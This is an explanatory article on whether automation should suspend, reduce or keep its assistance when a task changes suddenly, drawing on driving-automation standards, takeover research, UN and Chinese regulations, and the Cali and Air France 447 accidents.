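# Suspending, Reducing or Keeping AI Assistance When the Task Suddenly Changes

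## Takeovers, handovers and sudden changes of goal

A task can change while a machine is helping a person do it. A car that steers itself along a motorway may reach a closed lane, or its driver may decide to leave at the next exit. The automation can then stop helping, withdraw its help in steps, or carry on. Researchers have studied this choice most closely in automated driving, where a badly timed switch can cause a crash within seconds, and most of the vocabulary comes from that field.

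### Who watches the road, and who responds at the limit

Engineers describe driving automation using six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full automation on all roads). SAE International, an association of vehicle and aerospace engineers, and ISO, the international standards body, jointly maintain the scale. iTeh Standards' *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* assigns a level by the role the designers intend for the person, whatever the person actually does. Someone who ignores the road while using cruise control is still the driver. Levels apply to individual features rather than whole cars, so one car can offer Level 2 in town and Level 3 in a motorway jam.

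At Level 2, the automation steers and controls speed, but the person must watch the road constantly and respond to whatever the automation cannot handle. Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee responsible for the standard, explains in SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021) that a Level 2 system does not detect and respond to everything, so the driver has to be ready to act with or without notice, for instance when another car cuts in or something falls off a truck. Mercedes's MB.Drive Assist Pro can take a car from the start of a city trip to its destination, but it is still Level 2 because the person must supervise it directly, as DeMattia explains in *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027*.

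At Level 3 the automation does all of the driving, including watching the road. The person may do something else but must still respond when the automation reaches its limit. NHTSA's *Levels of Automation*, a summary from the US road safety regulator, describes the arrangement as "System drives, you must be available to take over upon request." The signal to resume driving is called a takeover request. In the iTeh Standards text, a Level 3 system can keep driving for "at least several seconds" after the request. In one example there, a traffic-jam feature comes upon a crash scene it cannot handle, and the person takes over and steers around it. In another, a radar sensor fails, and the automation slows down but keeps driving for several seconds so that the person can take over smoothly. If the person never responds, the vehicle may bring itself to a controlled stop in its path. Some Level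 3 systems can also pull onto a clear shoulder by themselves, but they remain at Level 3 because they cannot guarantee a safe stop everywhere.

Without relying on anyone on board, a Level 4 system must watch the road within its permitted area and perform a minimal risk manoeuvre when it reaches its limit. For example, it might switch on the hazard lights, steer to the shoulder, park and summon help. The standard allows a Level 4 system to refuse a passenger who tries to take over during the manoeuvre, if refusing lowers the risk of a crash.

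Level 4 is now an everyday service in some cities. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*, reports a new driverless service on the Las Vegas Strip and robotaxi fleets growing on three continents. Level 3, the focus of most takeover research, has progressed less steadily. Mercedes offered a Level 3 system for slow motorway traffic but dropped it in January 2026 in favour of Level 2. Lambert (2026), in *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*, reports that Volkswagen has begun Level 3 tests in Hefei and aims to deliver cars in 2027.

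### One takeover, from the request to stable driving

Researchers use "takeover" and "handover" loosely. Maggi, Romano and colleagues (2022), in *When terminology hinders research*, reviewed more than 300 papers and found that some used the two words as synonyms and others used either one for the whole transition. They propose treating the two as parallel processes, using "handover" for one party giving up all or part of the driving and "takeover" for the other party taking it on.

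When a Level 3 car's automation reaches its limit while the occupant is watching a video, the car first issues a takeover request as a sound, a light, a vibration or some mix of these. The occupant then has to look up at the road and disengage from the video, which takes both mental and physical work. Wintersberger, Green and Riener (2017) point out in *Am I Driving or Are You or Are We Both?* that somebody who is eating, gaming or sitting in a rotated seat may need extra time for the physical part alone.

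The driver then has to work out where the other cars are, which lanes are free and why the request came, and may have hands and feet on the controls before finishing. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, cite experiments in which the time to get physically ready hardly differed between scenarios, perhaps because the movement is close to a reflex. Having hands on the wheel is therefore poor evidence that the driver knows what to do.

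The next event is the first real control input. Liang and colleagues give the usual thresholds as a steering angle above 2 degrees or a brake pedal pressed past 10% of its travel. In the common design, the automation switches off at this moment. Takeover time runs from the takeover request, or from the critical event if there is no request, to this first input. Wintersberger and colleagues suggest a brake threshold of 5%, which would give the same driver a slightly shorter takeover time.

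After the first input the person is driving, though perhaps not well. Maggi, Romano and Carsten (2020) note in *Transitions Between Highly Automated and Longitudinally Assisted Driving* that earlier studies found drivers need up to 15 seconds to steady the car's path. Wintersberger and colleagues therefore separate a "sufficient" handover, when the driver is physically able to drive, from a "full" one, when the driver also has a complete picture of the situation and stable control. Takeover quality is how safely and steadily the person drives after the first input. It can be poor even when the takeover time is short, for example if the driver swerves after one second.

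Papers on takeovers can use different names for the same interval, so comparing them requires checking what each study timed. Gold and colleagues, whose 2013 experiment shaped the field, used "take-over time" for the amount of warning the driver receives, according to Maggi and colleagues. Most later authors call that interval the time budget, which runs from the takeover request to the point at which the automation can no longer cope or a collision would occur.

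For a fixed obstacle, the time budget is the distance to it divided by the car's speed, provided the car holds its speed and lane. At 100 km/h (27.8 m/s), a 7-second budget is 194 m of road and a 5-second budget is 139 m. If the driver needs 2.5 seconds to make the first input, which is roughly the average in published experiments, the car travels 69 m before the driver responds. That leaves 125 m of the longer distance and about 70 m of the shorter. Stopping in 125 m requires braking at about 3.1 m/s², while stopping in 70 m requires about 5.6 m/s², which is nearly twice as hard and more than half the acceleration of gravity.

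Gold and colleagues compared takeover time budgets of five and seven seconds, and seven has since become a common choice in experiments. Liang and colleagues use a scheme that counts any budget of eight seconds or less with a collision ahead as high urgency. In SAE International's interview, however, Wendling says that at Level 3 it makes no sense to hand a time-critical situation to the person, and that the vehicle has to manage such situations before it gives up control. Many laboratory takeovers are therefore more urgent than any that a well-designed Level 3 car should produce. They may be closer to what a Level 2 driver faces when the automation misses something.

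### Three kinds of sudden change

In the first kind, the automation reaches its limit. A sensor fails, the lane markings fade, or the car reaches the end of the roads it was designed for. The person's goal has not changed and the traffic may be ordinary, but the automation can no longer do its job reliably. It may detect the problem and issue a takeover request, or it may fail without detecting anything, in which case the person has to notice.

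In the second kind, an event in the world requires a different manoeuvre. If a lorry sheds part of its load, for example, keeping to the lane at a steady speed is no longer right. The automation may be quite capable of braking or swerving. Whether it should do so or leave the manoeuvre to the person depends on how well each can perform it in the time left. The first two kinds often occur together. The crash scene in the SAE and ISO standard, for example, is an event on the road and also a limit for that particular traffic-jam feature.

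The third kind starts when the person's goal changes. A passenger feels sick, or the driver remembers an errand and decides to take the next exit. The sensors and automation are working properly and the road is clear, but the car is still heading for the old destination. Nothing outside the car reveals the change, so either the person has to tell the automation, or the automation has to infer the new goal from what the person does, such as tugging the steering wheel. This is called goal inference, and it is hard partly because the driver may have tugged the wheel by accident, for example while reaching for a coffee.

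### Who starts a transition and who ends up in control

Lu and de Winter (2015), in *A review and framework of control authority transitions in automated driving*, define a transition as a change from one steady state of driving to another, where the state depends on who steers, who controls speed and how closely the driver has to monitor. They sort transitions into four types by whether the driver or the automation starts the transition and which of them is in control after it.

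| Started by | In control afterwards | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | Driver | The driver prefers to drive, or notices that the automation has failed |
| Driver | Automation | The driver judges the automation fit to drive and switches it on |
| Automation | Driver | The automation reaches a limit or detects a fault, and requests a takeover |
| Automation | Automation | The driver has a heart attack, or the car joins a platoon of automated vehicles |

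Lu and de Winter call a transition active when the party that starts it also ends up in control, since that party is usually prepared, and passive when the other party ends up in control. They worry most about passive transitions in which the automation hands control to the driver, because an unprepared driver can crash. They suggest that this is why most simulator experiments study such transitions. They would let the automation take control without the person's consent only if the person would be hurt otherwise.

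Maggi and colleagues (2020) dispute the idea that a driver who starts a transition is ready for it. They argue that a long stretch of automated driving takes drivers out of the loop, meaning that they neither control the car nor follow the task closely enough to step in well, and that deciding to take over does not reverse this. On this view, a bored driver who takes the wheel on a whim may be about as unprepared as one who has just been asked to take over. The objection seems right, at least for drivers who have not been looking at the road.

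Lu, de Winter and three co-authors later added a third question to the scheme in *Human factors of transitions in automated driving*, asking whether the transition is optional or mandatory. Neither version covers every change of goal. Lu and de Winter exclude the driver who sets a new speed on the cruise control without switching it off, because the goal is different but control has not moved. A sudden change is therefore not the same as a transition, since the person's goal can change completely while the automation goes on driving.

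### Suspending, reducing and keeping assistance

In Lu and de Winter's model, steering and speed each have one switch for the person and one for the automation, with adjustable weights for periods when both are on. A simplified version for steering is

$$u(t) = w(t)\,u_{\text{auto}}(t) + \bigl(1 - w(t)\bigr)\,u_{\text{person}}(t)$$

where *u* is the steering that the car carries out and *w*, between 0 and 1, is the automation's control authority, its share of influence over what the machine does. Speed has a weight of its own.

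Suspending assistance means dropping *w* from 1 to 0 instantly, for steering and speed together. This is traded control, in which only one party has control at a time. A warning may come first, but *w* stays at 1 until it ends. Reducing assistance means lowering *w* through intermediate values, or releasing steering first and speed later. Control is shared while both parties act on the same task at once. Wintersberger and colleagues call the curve that the transfer follows a control transition function, which could be a straight line, an exponential or an S-shape. They observe that most experiments up to 2017 had released control immediately. Keeping assistance means leaving *w* at 1 and letting the automation deal with the change, if necessary by a minimal risk manoeuvre.

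In one scenario, an automated car travelling at 100 km/h approaches a stopped car 194 m ahead in its lane, and the lane to its left is free.

If the design suspends assistance, the automation issues a takeover request and holds its lane and speed. After 2.5 seconds the driver turns the wheel and the automation switches off. The driver then has 125 m, or 4.5 seconds at that speed, to steer around the stopped car or brake behind it without assistance. A Level 2 car that never detected the obstacle issues no request, and it travels another 28 m for each second that the driver fails to notice the obstacle.

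A design that reduces assistance could start braking gently, say at 2 m/s², at the moment of the request. When the driver's first input comes 2.5 seconds later, the car has slowed to 82 km/h and still has 131 m to go, or 5.8 seconds at that speed. The driver then steers while the automation continues to control the speed, and its steering force on the wheel fades over the next few seconds. Until it has faded, that force may pull towards the centre of the lane the driver is trying to leave.

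If assistance stays on, the automation changes lane or stops without any action from the person. It doesn't have to wait for the person to stop reading, so it can use the whole 194 m, and braking at about 2 m/s² is enough. However, stopping leaves the car standing in a lane of moving traffic, which is also a risk.

Which of these is sensible depends on what has changed. If a failing radar prompted the request, keeping assistance on could send the car towards an obstacle that the automation no longer detects reliably. If the sensors are sound and the stopped car is just an obstacle, the automation may well react faster than a driver who has to look up first. If the driver recognises the people standing beside the stopped car and wants to pull in behind them, an automated overtake would take the driver past them.

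## The case for suspending assistance

The first argument for suspending assistance is that the person knows about a new goal before the system does. When a driver decides to leave the motorway at an exit 1 km ahead, the system can only start inferring the new goal once the driver acts. Pilots are often in the same position. When an air traffic controller offers a different runway by radio, the crew hears the offer while the aircraft's computers still hold the old plan.

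The automation keeps working towards the old goal until somebody changes its instructions. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, defines an "unintended autoflight state" in its guidance for airlines, *Flightpath Management* (2022), as any situation in which the automation guides the aircraft in a way the pilots do not intend. The FAA adds that this can happen without any failure.

Giving the automation its new goal takes attention at a moment when people have little to spare. The driver has to find the right screen, enter a destination and check the route while looking for the exit. Pilots have more to enter and can easily make mistakes. The FAA cites an airline industry sample in which pilots failed to notice 44% of the errors they made in entering data or using the automation.

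The last premise is that undivided control makes it clear who is responsible. The FAA wants one pilot at a time to control the aircraft's path, and it recommends a spoken exchange whenever control passes from one pilot to the other. The first pilot says "You have the flight controls", the second answers "I have the flight controls", and the first repeats the phrase and looks to confirm the transfer. The rule addresses a problem that analysts have found in some accidents and incidents, where both pilots ended up flying and neither was monitoring. Supporters of suspension apply the same rule to automation. If it keeps steering after the goal has changed, the person may be unable to tell which movements of the wheel are their own.

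If all four premises hold, the quickest way to get the vehicle going where the person wants is to cut the automation's control authority to zero and let the person steer. But two of the premises are open to challenge. The claim about attention depends on the interface, since a driver who could redirect the car by saying "take the next exit" would have little reason to take the wheel. The claim about responsibility is weaker than it looks, because a rule can settle who is responsible while the automation stays on. The FAA, for example, treats the pilot flying as in control whether the autopilot is on or off.

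### Stepping down a level

Airlines faced this problem in the 1980s, when aircraft such as the Boeing 757 came into service with a flight management system, a computer that stores the planned route and can fly it through the autopilot. Pilots enter the route on a keypad, and a map display shows it as a magenta line.

By 1996 American Airlines was worried about how its crews used automation, and it asked Warren Vanderburgh, a captain and instructor, to work on the problem. *Stepping down in automation* (Air Facts Journal, 2020) reports that his group analysed accidents, incidents and violations and attributed 68% of them to mismanaged automation. That figure covers only cases where something went wrong, so it doesn't show how many errors automation prevented. In April 1997 Vanderburgh gave a lecture at the airline's training academy called "Children of the Magenta Line". The title refers to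 pilots who have come to depend on following the line.

Vanderburgh described three levels of automation. At the lowest level, the pilot flies by hand. At the middle level, the pilot gives the autopilot short-term instructions, such as a compass heading to hold or a rate of descent. At the highest level, the flight management system directs the autopilot for hours at a time. He advised pilots to step down a level when things go wrong or get complicated.

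How far to reduce automation depends on the change. If a controller reroutes an aircraft during its descent, Air Facts Journal advises the pilot to select a rate of descent, and perhaps a heading, before typing in the new route, so that the aircraft is doing something simple and predictable while the pilot looks down to type. For a late runway change with the airport in sight, the advice is to "step down three levels and just fly the plane." Vanderburgh's rule, which Deener gives in *Magenta line*, is that a pilot at low altitude who is wondering what the automation is doing should disconnect it, control the aircraft, and troubleshoot the electronics once the flight path is stable.

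Only some of this is full suspension. At the middle level, the autopilot still holds the wings steady, and the pilot takes back only the choice of where to go. Pilots first turn off the part of the automation that contains the old plan. A car could similarly cancel its route but continue to keep its lane.

The FAA now has reservations about ranking automation by level. Pilots can switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and the guidance display on and off independently, and the resulting combinations have no clear order from low to high. The FAA therefore advises airlines against defining rigid levels, apart from "everything is on" and "everything is off". It recommends that crews be able to disengage a system that is not responding as intended, or return it to its previous state, and it leaves the choice of combination to their judgement. It does not tell them to switch everything off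 whenever plans change.

### American Airlines Flight 965

The best-documented case of a late change of plan going wrong happened sixteen months before Vanderburgh's lecture. On 20 December 1995, a Boeing 757 flying from Miami crashed into a mountain near Cali, Colombia, killing 159 of the 163 people on board. The *Cali Accident Report* (1996), the official account by Colombia's aviation authority, Aeronautica Civil, found nothing wrong with the aircraft and ruled out weather as a cause.

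The flight had left Miami almost two hours late, and the captain wanted to make up time. The crew had planned to land on runway 01, and its approach was stored in the flight management system. At 21:36 the controller asked whether they could take runway 19 instead, which they could reach by flying straight in. The first officer said, "We'll have to scramble to get down. We can do it," and the two pilots agreed to the change within four seconds.

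About a minute earlier, the captain had told the system to fly directly to the Cali radio beacon. The software then removed every intermediate point from the display, including Tulua, the beacon where the new approach began. The crew passed Tulua without realising it and kept looking for it ahead.

They next tried to head for Rozo, a beacon close to the runway. The approach chart labelled Rozo with the letter R, so one of the pilots typed R. The system listed twelve beacons with that identifier, nearest first, and the pilot chose the top one, which was Romeo, near Bogotá, 132 miles east-northeast of Cali. The company that supplied the database had already given R to Romeo, and pilots could call up Rozo only by typing its full name. Airline procedure required the pilot to check the entry and get the other pilot's approval before executing it, but the pilot did neither.

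The aircraft turned left and flew east for about a minute, still descending in the dark between two mountain ranges. "Uh, where are we?" the first officer asked. When the pilots realised they were off course, they turned right, back towards the runway's extended centreline, but a ridge now lay in between. The ground proximity warning sounded at 21:41:15. The voice recording ended 13 seconds later, about five minutes after the controller's offer.

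Much of this fits the case for suspension. The pilots knew about the new runway at once, but the computer's memory, recovered from the wreckage, showed that its stored route still ended with the approach to runway 01. Trying to correct the computer used up attention that the pilots needed for the terrain. Aeronautica Civil named four probable causes. One was the crew's failure to go back to basic radio navigation, which means steering by the beacons' own signals, once the flight management system became confusing and demanded too much work. It recommended training pilots to recognise when the computer is hindering them and to stop using it.

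Other findings give less support to suspending assistance. Aeronautica Civil lists eight tasks that the crew took on by accepting runway 19, and only three involved the flight management system. Pilots flying by hand would still have had to find and study the chart, recalculate speeds and heights, descend faster, and watch their course while talking to the controller. The crew started the descent themselves, and their failure to abandon the approach was another of the probable causes. Climbing away would have helped more than switching the computer off, though that would have freed some attention.

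Before the crash, American had already told its pilots in recurrent training to use charts and partly or completely disengage the flight management system when it was adding to their confusion. The course used the example of a 1992 crash near Kathmandu, in which a Thai Airways crew flew into a mountain while both pilots were working at the same kind of computer. Over 95% of American's pilots had attended, probably including these two. Aeronautica Civil concluded that telling crews to turn off the automation is "insufficient", because the advice may have no effect when they need it most. It added that pilots who have lost track of their situation cannot be expected to recognise this.

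One remedy added automated help rather than reducing it. According to the FAA's *Boeing 757-223*, a page of lessons from the accident, the crash prompted the requirement for terrain awareness and warning systems in transport aircraft. These systems warn the pilots but leave the flying to them.

### Resetting a goal as part of having control

A recent argument about AI gives the case for suspension a more general basis. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) observes that people who warn about losing control of AI seldom define control. It proposes that being in control means being able to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. A person, a company or a whole society may set the goals, and whatever they use to achieve them is their "system", which may include an AI.

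On this definition, being able to set goals has to include being able to reset them, because people achieve some goals, fail at others and lose interest in the rest. After a rejection, a job applicant may send out more applications, or may eventually give up the search and retire early. Chin and colleagues count the inability to change goals as one way to lose control, and they note that a failure to reset a low-level goal can spread to higher-level ones. Flight 965 fits that description. The crew's larger goal of landing at Cali never changed, but they could not get a smaller one, the choice of runway, into the system in time.

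An AI system that keeps working towards an abandoned goal therefore takes some control away from its user, even if it is doing the job well and nobody would call it rogue. Chin and colleagues also describe AI interfering with people's choice of goals, such as when recommendation algorithms draw them from productive goals to unproductive ones.

This argument supports a guaranteed way to change the goal, but the case for suspension needs more than that. On this definition, someone who can redirect a system quickly and reliably is in control without switching it off, and Chin and colleagues say that people can keep control of what they care about without directly controlling the AI. Suspension becomes necessary when redirecting is too slow or too uncertain, as it was over Cali. A designer who accepts the argument should always give the person a way to suspend the assistance, but need not make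 the assistance suspend itself whenever the plan changes.

Part of the definition also counts against suspension. Besides setting goals, whoever is in control needs enough capacity to deal with obstacles, and Chin and colleagues list the loss of human skill after long use of AI among the things that reduce this capacity. Suspending assistance could therefore give a person full control without the means to reach the goal they set.

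### The unready person

The main objection to suspending assistance is that the change that makes a person want control may come when they are least able to use it, after a long period of not doing the task themselves. The FAA says airline pilots usually fly by hand only during takeoff and landing, and its analyses of accidents and incidents identify declining manual skill as a vulnerability even for these trained professionals. *Conversation Aviation* (2026), the magazine of the European regulator EASA, ranks aircraft upset, such as extreme pitch or bank, first among risks to commercial air transport. It lists degraded manual flying skills among the influences on that risk, along with mode confusion, high workload and unexpected automation behaviour.

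The standard example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The aircraft lost its airspeed information and the autopilot disconnected. According to Deener, the crew failed to understand the situation and react appropriately. A pilot who had flown the 757 commented under Air Facts Journal's article that stepping down to less automation can be scary for pilots who are already overloaded and "past rusty with hand flying". Deener also describes a case where stepping up is probably safer. A private pilot with little instrument training who strays into cloud may do better to let the autopilot make the turn back.

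Supporters of suspension reply that it should come earlier and that people should practise it. In the last seconds of Flight 965, the crew reacted quickly to the warning, disconnecting the autopilot and applying full power within two seconds. But they did not retract the speedbrakes, the wing panels they had raised to lose height. Aeronautica Civil cites a study estimating that if they had done so one second into the escape, the aircraft could have been 150 feet above the point where it struck. If they had suspended assistance when they accepted the new runway, they would have had several minutes to find such a mistake. A runway change is also a better trigger for suspension than a feeling of confusion, since confused pilots may not notice that they are confused.

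The FAA encourages airlines to have pilots occasionally fly whole departures and arrivals by hand, in suitable conditions. It wants simulator sessions to include unexpected takeovers from the automation, and it suggests a hand-flown visual approach starting 20 miles out without the usual guidance. One stated purpose of its training on transfer of control is to get pilots to take over before a situation becomes critical. In Europe, EASA gives similar advice in *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), a revised safety bulletin that is not mandatory. According to a summary by the flight school Swan Fly, also titled *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), EASA encourages manual practice on ordinary flights where workload, weather and airspace allow.

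The reply works best when the person's own goal has changed, because the person can then choose when to take over. At 100 km/h, a driver 1 km from an exit has 36 seconds, about five times the seven-second time budget common in takeover experiments, and can wait for the next exit if not ready. The reply does not work when a lorry sheds its load, because the driver had no earlier chance to take over. Practice is also harder to arrange for drivers than for pilots. Airlines can schedule simulator sessions and check the results, and the cockpit has a second pilot. Most motorists take one driving test and usually have nobody beside them whose job is to notice a mistake.

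## The case for keeping assistance on

When a lorry sheds its load in front of an automated car, the car must brake within a second or two, and the occupant may be reading. The automation is already monitoring the road and controlling the brakes, so handing control to the person uses up time in which the car could be slowing down. Supporters of keeping assistance on add that an unready person is a poor fallback even when there is more time. They also point out that the automation does not need information about what the person now wants, because it only has to bring the vehicle to a safe state, and the person can decide what to do from there.

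The argument assumes that the automation still works, so it is weaker when the change comes from a failed sensor than when it comes from an event on the road.

### Deadlines shorter than a takeover

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which sets the conditions for approving Level 3 motorway systems, illustrates how short the deadlines can be. It defines an imminent collision risk as one that the car cannot avoid by braking at less than 5 m/s². A car travelling at 100 km/h faces such a risk when a stationary obstacle is less than 77 m away, a distance it would cover in 2.8 seconds. A driver who makes the first input after 2.5 seconds would have 8 m left.

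Cars that cut in leave even less time. The regulation requires the automation to avoid a collision with a slower car moving into its lane if the time to collision, in seconds, satisfies

$$TTC > \frac{v_{\text{rel}}}{2 \times 6} + 0.35$$

where *v*<sub>rel</sub> is the difference in speed in metres per second. The first term comes from braking at 6 m/s². The distance needed to remove the speed difference is *v*<sub>rel</sub>² / (2 × 6), and dividing it by *v*<sub>rel</sub> turns it into a time. The other 0.35 seconds is an allowance for delay. If the other car is 10 m/s slower, the threshold is 1.2 seconds, at a gap of about 12 m. The threshold stays below 2.5 seconds for any speed difference up to about 93 km/h. The rule applies only if the other car's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds before it intrudes into the lane.

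These figures compare the automation with a person who has to take over. Someone who is already driving and looking ahead brakes sooner, so the figures do not show that automation is better than people at emergency braking in general.

Automatic emergency braking is the simplest form of assistance that stays on. It uses radar, a camera or both to measure the distance to whatever is ahead and how fast the gap is closing. Dividing the distance by the closing speed gives the time to collision. As this time falls, a typical system first warns the driver and then applies the brakes, with full force if necessary. It does not use the destination, so it works the same way when the driver's plan changes. It can still make mistakes, such as braking hard for an obstacle that is not there, which may cause a rear-end crash.

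Regulation 157 requires emergency braking and stability control to stay on when a driver takes over by switching off the Level 3 system, so even a design that suspends assistance keeps part of it running.

### Two withdrawals at a bad moment

In June 2022 the US regulator NHTSA reported on sixteen crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot, a Level 2 system, had hit emergency or road maintenance vehicles. On average, Autopilot disengaged less than one second before the first impact. A driver travelling at 100 km/h who braked at 8 m/s² for that whole second would still hit the obstacle at about 71 km/h, and drivers need time to react before they brake.

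NHTSA did not find that Autopilot switches off to shift blame to the driver, though some commentators interpreted the finding that way. The finding also does not show that the cars would have stopped if Autopilot had stayed on, because the main failure came earlier, when neither Autopilot nor the driver responded to the vehicle ahead. In the crashes with video, the scene would have been visible to the driver for an average of eight seconds before impact. Automatic emergency braking intervened in about half of the crashes. The sixteen cases are good evidence that a handover in the last second is useless, but weaker evidence about what the automation should do instead.

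The European Transport Safety Council, a road safety group in Brussels, makes a broader criticism of Level 2 in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules*. It says that expecting a driver to monitor a machine for long periods and then intervene in a split second is "a recipe for disaster".

The pilots of Air France Flight 447 had more time. Their Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009 when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. According to the final report of the BEA, France's air accident investigation authority, the autopilot disconnected because the speed readings no longer agreed. The flight controls also switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling, in which the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle. The captain was resting, so two co-pilots were in the cockpit.

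The co-pilot who was flying pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed from 35,000 feet to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but the crew never recognised the stall or made the inputs that would have ended it. The airspeed readings were wrong for only about a minute, but the aircraft hit the ocean 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

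Supporters of keeping assistance on see this as a case of automation handing over a problem just as it became hard. The autopilot could not have carried on as before, since it relied on the missing airspeed. But an aircraft in level cruise roughly maintains its speed and height for a while if its pitch and engine thrust stay the same, and holding pitch and thrust steady does not require an airspeed reading. A simpler automatic mode could have held them steady while the crew worked out what was wrong.

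But the handover did not make the crash inevitable. According to the BEA's report, more than a dozen earlier crews had lost their airspeed readings in similar conditions and got through safely. Some assistance also remained after the handover. The flight director, a pair of bars on the display that show the pilot where to point the nose, disappeared and came back several times, at times indicating a climb. The BEA thought the bars might have encouraged the co-pilot to keep pulling up, so partial assistance with a bad target may have been worse than none. It recommended a review of the logic by which the bars reappear.

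### What a Level 3 car does if nobody responds

Regulation 157 requires a Level 3 car's automation to keep driving after a takeover request, which the regulation calls a "transition demand". The car may slow down, but it must not stop unless the situation requires it. If the driver does nothing, a car that holds 100 km/h until it starts to brake goes through the following sequence.

| Time after the request | What happens | Distance covered |
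|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The car gives a visual signal with a sound, a vibration or both, and built-in screens stop showing films or games | 0 m |
| 4 s at the latest | The warning escalates and must include vibration | 111 m |
| 10 s at the earliest | The minimal risk manoeuvre begins and the hazard lights come on | 278 m |
| About 17 s | The car comes to a standstill, if it brakes at 4 m/s² throughout | 374 m |

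The ten seconds are the minimum time the automation must wait for the driver, not a time budget. The regulation requires the car to be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle at any speed at which the system operates, and this still applies after the request begins. In the example of the stopped car 194 m ahead, a car approved under these rules would have to brake rather than hold its lane and speed until the driver reacted.

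If the system knows about the change in advance, as with the motorway exit where its permitted road ends, the takeover request must come early enough for the car to stop before that point without the driver's help. At 130 km/h, the highest speed the regulation allows, driving for ten seconds and then braking to a stop at 4 m/s² takes 524 m.

The minimal risk manoeuvre should end wherever the danger is lowest in the circumstances. A system that operates above 60 km/h must be able to change lanes during the manoeuvre, for example to reach the hard shoulder. A slower system may stop the car in its lane. Afterwards the automation switches off, the hazard lights stay on, and the car must not move again without manual input. The driver cannot reactivate the system until the engine is restarted.

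After a severe failure, such as the loss of an essential control unit, the car may start the manoeuvre immediately. The regulation allows for the possibility that the automation can no longer meet its other requirements, but the system should still aim to transfer control safely to the driver. The driver therefore matters most as a fallback in the rare cases when the automation is most impaired.

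The regulation also requires the car to check that the driver is available to take over. The car must request a takeover if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the seat belt. It must treat the driver as unavailable unless at least two signs, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or use of a control, have each confirmed availability within the last 30 seconds. If the driver is considered unavailable, the car gives a warning, and it must request a takeover if the warning continues for 15 seconds.

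Drivers can override the system at any time, with some limits. Braking or accelerating switches it off only if the driver is also holding the wheel. During the few seconds of an emergency manoeuvre, the regulation lets the system overrule the driver. The car may delay the switch-off until the danger has passed, and it may weaken or ignore an input that would itself cause a collision.

### The rules adopted in 2026

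Regulation 157 covers only motorway lane-keeping systems. *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (Connected Automated Driving, 2026) reports that on 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle regulation forum adopted rules for automated driving systems in general, including cars with no driver. The rules consist of a global technical regulation, which countries write into their own law, and UN Regulation 185, under which countries recognise each other's approvals.

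In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, UN News expected the rules to take effect in about a month. But the formal notice for Regulation 185, which the United Nations (2026) sent on 30 July, gives participating countries six months to object. The regulation will be adopted unless more than one-fifth of them object, so it cannot take effect before about the end of January 2027.

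The new rules distinguish features that need a "fallback user", a person who must resume driving on request, from features that do not. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, an explanation by a vehicle security company, reports that a system that needs a fallback user must verify that this person is ready before it transfers control. If there is no fallback user, or the user does not respond, the vehicle must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition", a safe and controlled state. The system therefore cannot hand over control just by issuing a takeover request.

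The drafters disagreed over how far a person's presence should excuse the system from its duties. *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), an entry on the vehicle-rules site GlobalAutoRegs, summarises SAE's proposal to correct the guidance to make clear that both types of feature must aim to stop in a safe location and obey traffic rules while doing so. In October, according to GlobalAutoRegs, four governments and the European Transport Safety Council proposed a further limit for cars that need no fallback user. If an occupant asks to drive, the car should begin to switch off automated driving only if it can judge that person to be available. That would put a condition on the right to suspend assistance, which the previous section treated as part of being in control.

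Checking readiness is harder than requiring it. A camera can show that a driver is looking at the road, but ETSC points out in relation to the Level 2 rules that the driver may be thinking about something else. The new rules also prescribe less than Regulation 157 does. In a session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said the new rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety case and on monitoring cars in service than on pass-or-fail tests. Manufacturers could therefore check readiness in quite different ways.

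China's mandatory national standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, GB 44721-2026, takes effect on 1 July 2027 and replaces a voluntary standard from 2024. The system must be at least as safe as a qualified, attentive driver, according to *L3级自动驾驶系统须配驾驶人接管监测* (蔺, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report on the final text. A Level 3 system must monitor whether the driver is able to take over, and the standard sets out when a system must start a "minimal risk strategy" and how to carry it out. Under the February draft, if the driver did not respond, the car would have to move to a place where it did not obstruct traffic and stop there, according to Caixin's *China Raises Safety Bar for Level 3 Autonomous Cars* (2026). For slow systems, this draft rule is stricter than Regulation 157, which lets them stop in their lane.

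These rules also weaken the claim that assistance must be suspended to make responsibility clear, since responsibility can stay with the automation until a transfer is complete. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, argues that responsibility should not pass to the user while the automated system is driving.

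### Remote assistance

A robotaxi that encounters a situation it cannot interpret has no way to hand control to a passenger in the back seat. Stopping is safe in most places, but a fleet that stopped at all confusing roadworks would be impractical. Operators therefore employ people who can send guidance to the cars remotely.

Waymo, the largest US robotaxi operator, described in 2024 how its cars get remote help. The car sends a question to a human agent, who sees live camera views and a map of the surroundings. The agent might confirm that a lane is closed or suggest a path around an obstruction. The car treats the answer as one more piece of information and keeps control of the steering and brakes throughout. The guidance to the new UN rules takes the same approach. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposal under which "remote intervention" means support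 with tactical functions, such as choosing when to overtake or which lane to use, while the automation continues to perform the entire driving task.

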